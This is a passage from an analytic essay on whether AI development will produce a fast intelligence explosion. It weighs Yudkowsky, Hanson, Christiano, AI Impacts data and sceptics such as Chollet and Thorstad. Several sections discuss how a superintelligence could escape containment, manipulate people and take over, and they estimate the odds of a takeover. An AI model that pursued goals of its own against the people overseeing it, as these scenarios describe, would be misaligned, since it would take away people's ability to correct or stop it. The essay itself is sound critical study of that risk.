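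The claim depends on the concept of a rich domain, which is defined in *Rich domain*, another entry in the series. A domain is rich if its possibilities are too many and too irregularly arranged for people to find all the best strategies, and if people cannot easily use its known rules to prove that a given outcome is impossible. Noughts and crosses meets neither condition. A person can learn to play it perfectly, and even a superintelligence can then do no better than draw against them.

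Persuasion passes both tests. *Strong uncontainability* describes human psychology as complicated and partly unknown, and notes that the tricks people have found for exploiting it were often surprising. Biology is a mixed case. Chemists understand chemical reactions well enough to be confident that no mind, however capable, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. But a protein only 100 amino acids long can have any of 20¹⁰⁰ sequences, or about 10¹³⁰, and nobody can tell at a glance from the laws of chemistry what each would do in a living cell.

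Real situations are nearly always richer than the rules of a game suggest. *Real is rich* lists ways to win at chess that no chess book covers, including bribing the referee, drugging the opponent and swapping pieces while nobody is looking. Even an agent that isn't very intelligent can find unexpected options. *Rich domain* describes an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to produce a clock circuit but instead arranged its transistors into a radio. Still, *Real is rich* uses a modest working version of the claim, giving "at least a 1/3 probability" that a superintelligence is uncontainable if it can do anything more complicated than report which mathematical statements have proofs. That is ample reason for caution, but it falls far short of showing that people can foresee nothing.

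The air conditioner example is also less troubling than it first appears, because people in the eleventh century lacked the physics to understand it, while today's physicists know the laws that govern ordinary matter very well. *Strong uncontainability* answers that earlier generations were missing important laws, and asks why the present one should be the first to have the true ones. This is a fair reply, but surprises from a superintelligence seem more likely in psychology, biology and software, where people know many of the basic rules but few of their consequences.

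Chess offers some evidence, because people can study superhuman play. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* looks at AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess in 2017. AlphaZero rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries, and experts can follow most of its moves. It lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish, then the leading chess program. The essay also estimates, from ratings rather than a match, that a grandmaster should beat AlphaZero if it starts without its queen. One commenter compared different games and drew the opposite lesson, that an AI acting in the real world might be much harder to understand. People fully understand perfect play at noughts and crosses, but they don't understand some of AlphaZero's chess, and they find the best Go programs even harder to follow. Three games are weak evidence of a trend, but they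 fit what Yudkowsky's condition about rich domains would predict.

### No fire alarm

Yudkowsky argued against the hope that people who cannot foresee what a superintelligence would do could at least see it coming. He made this argument in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay announced in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do.

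The essay cites experts who thought a breakthrough was distant or impossible shortly before it happened, including some who went on to make it. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before his own pile did so. By 1942 he knew what was about to happen, but most physicists were outside the project and could not have known. Yudkowsky concludes that the date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, and that nearly everyone who forecasts it knows much less.

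He also thinks researchers judge how far away a goal is by how hard their work feels with present tools. Work at the frontier always feels hard, because leading researchers aren't paid to do what a student could finish in a week. At one conference, a panel of well-known researchers mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. Their examples were a robot that unloads a dishwasher without breaking anything, and a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. A few months later, a new method scored much higher on the schemas than earlier methods had, though still below 80%. When Yudkowsky wrote, the forecast had not been proved wrong and had a year left.

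He saw a survey of 352 researchers as further evidence that such forecasts do not come from any worked-out model. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people within 44 years, but when the question was about automating every *occupation*, the forecast for the same odds was 121 years.

The title refers to a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, compared with only 10% for those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky attributes this to people not wanting to look foolish by panicking alone. A fire alarm solves this problem, even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it too.

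Yudkowsky predicts that there will be no clear warning of AGI before it exists. Whenever AI does something impressive, people can reply that the task was easier than it had seemed, and they are often right. Deep Blue's victory mostly showed that a computer can play excellent chess without general intelligence. Some sceptics say they will believe AGI is near when they can see how to build it with their current tools, which is too late to be useful as a warning. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up is the sort of ambiguous sign he had in mind, since people can accept the figure and still disagree about what it leads to.

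The historical examples are not enough to support the essay's argument. Wright and Fermi are memorable because they were wrong, and Yudkowsky does not say how often experts make this kind of mistake. He grants that many people also said "fifty years" when fifty years was about right. He argues that the two situations feel the same to the people in them, which is a good reason to give a wide range of dates, but not to predict an early one. The record of AI forecasts is better evidence on this than these anecdotes.

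His argument about social signals holds up better, though its practical importance is less clear. In her reply to the essay, Katja Grace (2021) takes him to mean that no development in AI will make alarm publicly acceptable instead of embarrassing. That may well be true, but people took precautions over the ozone hole and recombinant DNA without any one moment when everyone agreed that worry was respectable. Concern can build gradually, so people may act even without an alarm.

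### Limits that apply to any mind

A superintelligence would still have to obey the laws of physics. The essay on AlphaZero points out that it would need energy from the same few sources as everyone else and equipment to move that energy around, and that its heat engines would have the same efficiency limit as human ones. An observer who does not know what a huge computer is working on can still predict that it will use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat.

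Chaos also limits prediction. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so exact forecasts eventually fail however good the forecaster is. Heninger and Johnson's *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* gives the standard example of weather, where detailed simulations become useless after about ten days. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day. Ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand, so measurements a thousand times as precise would extend the forecast by only ten days. Each further ten days would require another thousandfold improvement, and quantum uncertainty eventually rules out any further gain in precision.

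This limit often doesn't apply to totals and averages. Nobody can forecast the rain on a particular day next year, but climate records give a good idea of how much will fall over the year. Heninger and Johnson warn that in some chaotic systems, long-run averages also shift unpredictably. They think chaos in the brain probably makes some human behaviour unpredictable in principle, which would make precise, long-term manipulation of a person harder. They say the question is partly unsolved.

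In the comments, one reader objected that intelligence is mostly about steering events, which takes less foresight than predicting them. People deal with unpredictable weather by building houses that can withstand it, and a good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it. The objection is strong because a manipulator does not need to know what someone will do next month if it can watch how they react and adjust. But it does need to stay in contact with them, and other people can also watch and adjust.

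Kaj Sotala (2017), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, asks how much better than people a mind could get at prediction. He starts from research on human experts, who become skilled where there are reliable cues and quick feedback. Weather forecasters and chess masters have both, but intelligence analysts and stockbrokers often do not, and experience helps them much less. Some forecasts may be impossible for anyone. Sotala quotes the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who point out that Hitler, Stalin and Mao might each have been born female, and ask who could have predicted how the twentieth century would then have gone.

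Over shorter periods, some people forecast much better than others. Sotala's main evidence is the Good Judgment Project, a tournament in which volunteers gave probabilities for world events, such as whether Greece would leave the European Union by a certain date. The tournament used the squared error of these probabilities as the score. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.5. After a year, the best forecasters, called superforecasters, scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. On a yes-or-no question, those scores correspond to giving the right answer a probability of about 65% and 57%. A year later the superforecasters had reached 0.07, which corresponds to about 81%. They were also more accurate when forecasting 300 days ahead than the other volunteers were at 100 days, usually without special knowledge of the subject.

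Sotala puts part of their success down to weighing many possible causes, whereas a person's mental simulation of events normally handles only about three. An AI could track far more and follow several lines of research at once. Better tools can also make a field more predictable, as modern meteorology did for the weather.

He concludes that the limits of prediction do not meaningfully limit what AI could do, and that a takeover within days or weeks remains plausible. His evidence supports the first claim, since nothing suggests that human forecasters are close to those limits. The second is much weaker, because he bases it on not having found a way to prove that a takeover must take longer, which is not evidence that it would happen that quickly.

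The need for experiments could impose some minimum delay. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that predicting the physical world well can require building apparatus, running it and changing plans when, for example, the magnets are too weak. An AI designing a fusion plant would probably need many such rounds. Sotala replies that other skills need little new contact with the world. An AI could learn mathematics and software security largely on a computer, and could test its ideas about people against the large record of online conversation. The delay from experiments therefore depends on whether an AI could gain power through software and persuasion alone or would also need new physical technology.

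### Forecasting disaster without forecasting moves

It seems odd to be nearly certain that a superintelligence would kill everyone if nobody can foresee what it would do. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's book for lacking the evidence needed to support its title.

Yudkowsky and Soares use chess again to answer the question in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It. They could easily predict that Stockfish would beat them, even though they could not name its moves. In their view, the smarter an AI is, the surer people can be that it will achieve whatever it is aiming for.

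This answers the charge of contradiction but does not justify the forecast. Everyone knows Stockfish is trying to win, a win for one side is a loss for the other, and a long record of games shows who usually wins. None of that holds for superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that minds which are good at prediction tend to agree, whereas equally capable minds can steer towards completely different ends. We therefore can't infer anything about human survival from "It will get what it is steering towards" without knowing what it is steering towards.

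They fill the gap with further arguments. According to Lawfare, their book describes Stockfish's traps and defences as a kind of "wanting", argues that training an AI to succeed also trains it to want, and predicts that companies will struggle to control what a superintelligence wants. In his account of Vingean uncertainty, Yudkowsky also argues that an observer can be surer of an agent's means than of its ends. Someone who found superconducting cables in an alien machine could guess that they carried electricity efficiently without knowing the machine's purpose. Energy and materials are useful for almost any purpose, so an AI with almost any goal might take what people need to live.

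The forecast of disaster depends on these premises, and a person can accept everything said about chess and still reject any of them. Companies might succeed in shaping what their systems aim for. There might also be many AI systems and many groups of people with partly shared interests, which would be very unlike a two-player game.

Yudkowsky also argues that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. This is sometimes true. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it survives for an hour is less than one in a billion billion. But physicists can also use a well-tested theory to calculate the odds for every minute in between. Likewise, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it should be next month, and others can check. It is reasonable to expect similar checkpoints from a theory of AI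 disaster.

According to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, until at least 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky believed that transformative nanotechnology would probably appear suddenly, "no later than 2010", and would cause human extinction by default. The fire alarm essay's warning against confident dates applies to that forecast as much as to Wilbur Wright's.

Yudkowsky has since offered at least one way to test his view, his forecast to Christiano that economic growth would stay ordinary until the catastrophe. Spectacular growth beforehand would count against him, so his view is, strictly speaking, falsifiable. But people who expect no takeoff also predict ordinary growth, so each year of it fits both views equally well.

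## The gradualist case of Hanson and Christiano

Hanson and Christiano both expect AI to change the economy visibly before it far surpasses people, so ordinary growth right up to that point would be evidence against their view. Hanson bases his argument on how economies build up and share knowledge, and he mainly disagrees with Yudkowsky about whether one project could get far ahead of all the others. Christiano, who reasons from how engineers improve a product that people want, focuses mostly on what the world will look like just before the most powerful systems arrive.

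### Hanson's shared economy

In the 2008 debate, Hanson treated intelligence as a large stock of tools and knowledge, while Yudkowsky saw it as a general power that a good enough design might unlock. If Hanson is right, a very capable AI needs many separate innovations, and people all over the world will develop them. Few innovators can keep their innovations to themselves for long, because staff change employers, rivals copy products, and a firm often earns more by selling an invention than by hiding it. A project that cut itself off would have to reinvent what everyone else could buy. Hanson therefore expected growth, however fast, to be spread across an economy.

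Leaks are still common. In November 2026 Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought they had enough access to take most of the companies' work on algorithms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

But leaks keep rivals close to the leader only if the leaks spread fast enough. Suppose a rival is always six months behind. If ability doubles every year, the leader is 1.4 times as able as the rival, which is hardly a decisive lead. If it doubles every two weeks, six months is thirteen doublings, and the leader is about 8,000 times as able. Hanson's argument against a runaway project is therefore strongest when growth is fairly slow, but he expects growth to speed up.

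In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world output over the past two million years. His preferred model has three periods of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the one before. For comparison, he added the growth of animal brains, which is not a form of economic output.

| What was growing | Time to double | Speed-up over the previous row |
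|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Hunting economy | 224,000 years | about 150-fold |
| Farming economy | 909 years | about 250-fold |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | about 140-fold |

World output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. In his model, the change from farming to industry was still under way, and the doubling time was heading toward 6.3 years. If a fourth period brings a speed-up like one of these three, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In the abstract of another version of the paper, Hanson puts the possible doubling time in days.

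In Hanson's account, a fast-growing industry nearly always slows down when it becomes limited by the size of the economy around it. Very rarely, a new way of growing changes the rest of the economy so much that everything speeds up to match. How abruptly this happens depends on how the new activity relates to the old one. Farming competed with hunting for land and labour, so that transition is sharp in the model. Industry and farming helped each other, with better farming freeing workers for factories and factories supplying better farm tools, so the transition to industry was gradual. AI that replaced workers outright would be more like farming in this respect, so a sharp change would be likely under Hanson's own model.

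Hanson's forecast of a two-week doubling time rests on very little data. He had two population estimates for the whole period before 10,000 BC, and three past speed-ups to generalise from. He also tried a sum of four exponentials, which fitted almost as well (an average error of 1.8%, against 1.7% for his preferred model) but allows the next doubling time to be anything from under three weeks to four years. The preferred model does badly on timing. If industry had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the next period would have begun in 1976 or 1996, and both dates had passed when he revised the paper in 2000.

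*A note on historical economic growth* points out that one continuous acceleration, with no separate periods, could also have produced the same broad history. Hanson tested a simple version of this idea, a curve that reaches infinite output in 2004, and found an average error of 10%. He has reason to prefer his periods to that curve, but the figures are too rough to rule out other kinds of acceleration.

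In 2001 Hanson also built a more cautious model of an economy with machine intelligence. Growth in the model rises from 4.3% a year to roughly the rate at which computers improve, which he took to be 40%, so output doubles about every two years. His gradualism is thus about who shares in the growth, and it is compatible with growth far faster than anything people have seen.

### Christiano's slightly worse AI

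In "Takeoff Speeds", Christiano starts from the premises that a worse version of a machine is easier to make than a better one, and that a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would affect the world almost as much. If both are true, somebody will build the worse version first, and it will already have a large effect.

He supports this by arguing that investors have good reason not to wait for an AI able to take over the world. Suppose a company could raise enough money to train one. Six months earlier, half that sum would probably have bought a weaker AI that could still transform the economy, and whoever paid for it would have made enormous profits in the meantime.

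Christiano applies the same reasoning to self-improvement. Before any AI is very good at improving AI, there will be one that is mediocre at it, and the mediocre one will already have sped up research. Some opponents think a single missing ingredient separates today's AI from general intelligence. He replies that past technologies have seldom hinged on one missing ingredient, and he sees no special reason to expect AI to. Others say powerful AI will spread through the economy much faster than earlier kinds did. He agrees, but expects the systems in between to spread at an intermediate speed. He concedes that nuclear weapons are a serious exception to the pattern.

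Christiano called his view "slow takeoff", and the name has caused confusion. He meant that weaker AI would matter more, so AI would transform the world sooner relative to the arrival of superintelligence. Yudkowsky objected that this holds only if the date of superintelligence is fixed. In his view, a slow takeoff reaches its high point later than a fast one.

### A test in growth rates

To make the disagreement checkable, Christiano proposed a test. In a slow takeoff, world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. (Similarly, it will double over eight years before it doubles over two.)

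At 3% growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in eight years requires 9% a year, in four years 19%, in two years 41%, and in one year 100%. The test therefore asks whether the world will spend about four years growing at an average of 19% before it has a year of 100%. Here are two invented histories of the years just before the first one-year doubling:

| Years before the one-year doubling | Growth in history A | Growth in history B |
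|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12% | 3% |
| 3 | 17% | 5% |
| 2 | 22% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| Total over the four years | 108% | 55% |

History A passes the test and counts as a slow takeoff. History B fails, but people in it would still have had two extraordinary years of growth as a warning, so failing the test doesn't mean people get no notice.

The takeoff Christiano calls slow would not be slow in the ordinary sense. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a slow takeoff as one lasting decades or centuries. By Bostrom's definitions, much of what Christiano calls slow would be moderate, taking months or years. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, which criticises Christiano's reply to the chimpanzee argument, says that even Christiano's version happens much faster than on any mainstream view.

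Christiano was never certain that takeoff would be gradual. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. He put the more extreme scenario that Yudkowsky imagines at 10 to 20%.

### How often technologies jump

Christiano's argument relies on technology usually improving in small steps. The most thorough check on this is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020. The group looked for inventions that might have caused a jump, partly by asking the public for suggestions, and then chose measures of progress for which it could find historical data. It studied 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs.

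AI Impacts measured each jump in years of progress at the old rate. Suppose a machine's record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new design now reaches 800. Those 200 units would have taken a hundred years at the old rate but took only five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump large if it was worth at least a hundred years, and robust if, in its subjective judgement, the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside it.

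Ten events passed both tests:

| Event | What jumped | Approximate size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,100 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,300 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 230 |
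| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the ocean | 350 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the ocean | 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Some of these jumps mattered less than their size suggests. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains that the first telegraph cable needed 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words, and that the cable worked for only about a month. Nuclear weapons were thousands of times as powerful for their weight as earlier explosives, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in the cost of a given amount of destruction.

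The size of a jump also depends on the growth curve the researcher expects. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Measured against an exponential curve, it was 400 years early. But naval ships had been growing faster and faster, and measured against that accelerating curve, it was only 11 to 13 years early.

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large and robust jump. AI Impacts describes this figure as a loose upper bound for technology in general, because it looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps. A separate survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, counted 12 big jumps among 50 technologies and guessed that a third of those jumps would hold up under closer study. That gives a rate of 8%, which its author suspects is still too high.

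The yearly rate is much lower, about one large and robust jump per trend every thousand years. This rate probably understates the risk today, since some trends span millennia with few records and most of the jumps came after 1800. Grace also reports that large and robust jumps accounted for, on average, 14% of the progress in a trend. That figure is less favorable to gradualists, because it means that these jumps, though rare, account for a fair share of progress.

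Christiano had argued that progress is smooth in whatever people are trying hard to improve and abrupt in everything else. The study gives this some support. Measures of a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size or a gun's rate of fire, averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. The Paris Gun fits the idea very well. German engineers built it to shell Paris from 75 miles away, and as a by-product it raised the height record from about one mile to about 25. Grace lists a direct test of the idea as future work.

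The record for crossing the Atlantic gives Yudkowsky's argument some support. Aeroplanes got faster for years without affecting the record, because they could not fly far enough. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. The first aeroplane to cross without stopping, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Steady progress had reached a threshold, much as it did in Fermi's pile. Still, a sudden change in one measure can be predictable from others. Anyone who followed both the speed and the range of aeroplanes could have seen this jump coming, and Grace thinks the same of the missile.

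Progress also tended to be faster after a jump. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of growth, and in fourteen of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a real jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress rather than a return to the old trend.

These base rates justify a low starting probability for a very large jump in any particular measure of AI. They don't show whether self-improving AI would jump in capability, because none of the 38 trends involved a technology that could do the work of its own inventors. Only two of the trends concerned AI: the ratings of chess programs and the error rate in recognising images. Neither had a jump of ten years or more, but the record for images covered just two years before the program that might have caused one.

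### Where the 2021 dialogues broke down

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through "Takeoff Speeds" paragraph by paragraph on a chat server and then argued with Christiano about it for several hours. They did not converge, largely because they disagreed about which observations would be relevant.

Yudkowsky and Christiano first disagreed about how much effect a nearly complete technology would have. Yudkowsky said that a system with 95% of the necessary technology need not have even 10% of the effect. He asked which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value, and which forerunner of Bitcoin handled a tenth as many transactions. Christiano replied that if some AI could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, an AI from years earlier could have done it in a month, so the earlier one would have taken off first. His reply holds if developers keep pushing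 each system as far as it will go, but not if the earlier system's improvements die out, as a chain reaction does in a nuclear pile just below the critical point. Neither man could show which case applies to AI.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about the effect of investment. Christiano expected investment in AI to reach hundreds of billions of dollars and perhaps trillions, by which time nobody would find an easy improvement that everyone else had missed. He thought AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, improved so sharply on earlier programs because a large laboratory had entered a field previously led by individual programmers. Yudkowsky thought important inventions often come from an unfashionable part of a big field. The Wright brothers, for example, spent a tiny fraction of what the world was spending on transport. He said the path to general AI might lie in the middle of the boom,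 but he would not assume so by default. Spending has since grown much as Christiano expected, which makes a surprise breakthrough on a small budget less likely but does not rule it out.

Christiano also wanted to compare the speed of AI research with and without help from AI. He said AI would at some point double the whole field's productivity. The next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three. AI would overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, so productivity would then be doubling in something like a year, not a few weeks. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the progress of AI as a whole, and asked what the vertical axis of the graph would be. Capabilities indexes are an attempt at such an axis, and METR's assessment of Anthropic depends on one. Their existence favours Christiano, although a score built from benchmarks may miss the ability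 that matters most.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed most about economic output. Yudkowsky believed regulation would keep most of the gains from AI from showing up in output. By 2021 scientists could design a vaccine in a day, and nearly all the remaining delay came from trials, approval and other procedures, so a cleverer designer would barely speed things up. Rules also limit house building and the movement of workers. Christiano answered that factories, solar panels, robots and chips leave plenty of room for growth, and that some countries would surely allow it. Yudkowsky did say that a year of 10% world economic growth, clearly caused by AI, would look to him like the beginning of Christiano's scenario. Christiano thought such a year would very likely come before any catastrophe.

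Finally, they could not agree on how to judge from events who was right. Christiano offered to bet on almost anything and complained that Yudkowsky claimed credit for surprises he had not forecast. Yudkowsky answered that his confident beliefs concerned a later stage, and that for the near future he too would extend existing trends. In the comments they did find one question on which their odds clearly differed, how soon AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano has the stronger argument here, because events before Yudkowsky's later stage cannot confirm a theory that makes no distinctive predictions about them.

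### Christiano in November 2026

By late 2026 Christiano was warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He opened three public lectures in Toronto with this warning, which he called his most important sentence, as Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*. By a takeover he meant that AI systems would be pursuing goals of their own, and that people who tried to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano had led alignment work at OpenAI, headed the US government's AI Safety Institute, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he stressed that he was speaking only for himself.

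A week later, Christiano gave shorter dates in an interview with Patel. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying there is "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. Patel describes this as superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government, and Christiano used similar words himself. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano said it was urgent to find out whether such AI is three, six or twelve months away. He put the risk of an actual takeover within the year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers race ahead without precautions.

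Constantin reports that two developments had influenced him. AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, and METR had published its finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up. He warned of AI doing more and more of the work of AI research, which would quickly increase both the amount and the quality of that research.

This is the same process he described in 2021, in which one doubling takes six months and the next takes three. As with the computers in Yudkowsky's early illustration, the doublings come faster and faster but the curve has no break. Mowshowitz finds Christiano's picture remarkably close to the one he might have given in 2016, apart from the timing. Christiano has therefore not adopted Yudkowsky's view of the mechanism, though smooth progress can still be fast enough to leave a government only a few months to act.

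His forecast about the economy is holding up less well. "Takeoff Speeds" predicted that weaker AI would radically change the world before extremely powerful AI arrived. Suppose superintelligence arrives by November 2027 and doubles world output within the following year. To pass Christiano's test, output would have to have doubled over an earlier four-year period, growing about 19% a year. The world economy has been growing by only a few per cent a year, so this would be a fast takeoff by his definition. His forecast could still pass the test if factories and robots took so long to build that output grew 19% a year for four years before it doubled in one. But that growth would come after superintelligence, too late to serve as a warning.

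Christiano saw this weakness in 2021, when he told Yudkowsky that his own prediction would have been wrong if AI had utterly transformed the world by 2025, because some of its assumptions would have failed. He had also always given a fast takeoff a probability of about a third. A one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year is therefore consistent with his earlier view, and it leaves a two-in-three chance that the economy has more time to show the effects he predicted.

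Christiano's advice now depends heavily on leaks, which Hanson had expected to keep any one project from getting far ahead. Christiano fears that if a company slowed down for safety, a rival state could steal its models or methods and continue the work. He wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them. He estimates that fixing their security would take at least some months and possibly six to twelve, which could be as long as the whole period he is worried about.

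## The sceptical case that no explosion will come

Some people who follow AI closely do not share Christiano's alarm, though few of these sceptics still deny that AI helps with AI research. In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) accepts that AI tools are abruptly changing research jobs and expects a year or more of rapid progress, but he does not think this leads to a fast takeoff.

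In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) splits the case for imminent superintelligence into three predictions: that AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly produce systems far beyond the best humans, and that those systems will transform the world very soon after. People can doubt each prediction separately, and each doubt calls for different evidence. If the feedback loop stalls, the signs should appear in how much research effort each improvement takes. If the loop works but the world changes slowly, the evidence will come from how firms, hospitals and governments adopt new tools. Some people also doubt that "superintelligence" describes anything an AI could be, which is partly a matter of definition.

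*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that people often confuse faster progress in the models with faster change in society. We can't conclude from a sluggish economy that no laboratory will build superintelligence, or from a laboratory breakthrough that hospitals will soon work differently.

### Science as a self-improving system

The AI researcher François Chollet made one of the best-known arguments against the self-improvement loop in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He thinks intelligence depends on a body, an environment and tools just as much as on the brain or program where Yudkowsky locates it. He doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for more than a few days. Most of what people can do comes from civilisation, including language, books and computers, so in his view one very clever mind cannot get far by improving only itself.

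Civilisation improves itself, and Chollet's main example is science. Better science leads to better instruments and computers, which help scientists. Chollet judges that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, even though there were far more researchers. Their number doubles every 15 to 20 years, so it grows six- to tenfold in half a century. On Good's reasoning, one might have expected an explosion. Chollet thinks the extra effort goes into harder problems, longer training and keeping up with more colleagues.

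Progress in physics has no agreed unit, so the claim that it has been steady is only an impression. A deeper problem with the comparison is that a discovery in physics does not produce more physicists, who take over twenty years to raise and train. An AI company that halves the cost of running its models can run twice as many artificial researchers on the same chips almost at once. Science therefore shows that a growing effort can yield steady progress, but it is little guide to a case in which the progress itself increases the effort.

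Chollet's point about tools is also weaker against today's models than against the isolated program of Yudkowsky's 2008 posts, because today's models learn from civilisation's written record and use its software. Salvaggio (2026) asks in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* what the "self" is. At present it is probably a whole company, including its staff, chips and data as well as its models. Chollet could reasonably cite this as support, though a company can change much faster than a civilisation.

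METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed is evidence against a steady pace. Salvaggio advises caution about the estimate because Anthropic commissioned the assessment, METR has close ties to the industry, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion.

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson quoted Chollet as saying that AI still "cannot operate without supervision" and that it could not do any job from 2022 from beginning to end. If he is right, that is good evidence against the rapid replacement of workers but weaker evidence against the self-improvement loop, since AI could speed up AI research considerably before it could do all of a researcher's job.

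### Harder ideas and slow steps

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) questions the assumption that a self-improving system's intelligence would keep growing at an accelerating rate. Because few things grow like that for long, he puts the burden of proof on those who predict such growth, and he finds that Chalmers and others have not met it.

One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. For decades chip makers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but economists have calculated that keeping this up eventually took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This means each researcher's contribution fell by roughly 7% a year over four decades.

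Chalmers defends his proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, whose somewhat greater ability produced the idea of the computer, while the average person produced nothing comparable. But Turing was working when the most basic ideas in the subject had not yet been discovered. An equally gifted person today would have to look much harder for an idea of the same importance. The example shows that ability matters at a given moment, but it doesn't show whether greater ability still produces equally large gains as a field matures.

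Forethought's researchers accept that ideas get harder to find, but in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* they find that AI software probably improves faster than the research effort behind it grows. If so, AI that supplied its own research effort would gain more from each round than it lost to the extra difficulty. The futurist Ramez Naam (2026) sides with the sceptics in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. Thorstad's figure for the chip industry cannot settle the matter, because it shows rising difficulty where people had to supply all the extra effort.

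Thorstad also argues that one slow step can hold back a whole process, however much the others speed up. In the keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) said that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work to begin with. The rest is deciding what to build, and testing, maintaining and answering for the result. If AI wrote and debugged code instantly, the whole job would go only one and a half times as fast.

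AI research has bottlenecks of its own. Forethought points to the fixed supply of chips for experiments and the months it can take to train each new model, and expects these to slow an explosion but not necessarily prevent it. The objection is strong while people still have to do the steps that AI cannot, and it weakens as AI takes over more of them. Chips and training time would remain limits even if AI did everything.

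Thorstad was right that Good and Chalmers had little evidence for a long acceleration. But a burden of proof is a rule for deciding what to believe when evidence is missing, not which risks are safe to ignore. Williams broadly sympathises with the sceptics but finds none of their arguments decisive. He thinks collective decisions should give heavy weight to the possibility that the sceptics are wrong.

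### How much of AI research a computer can check

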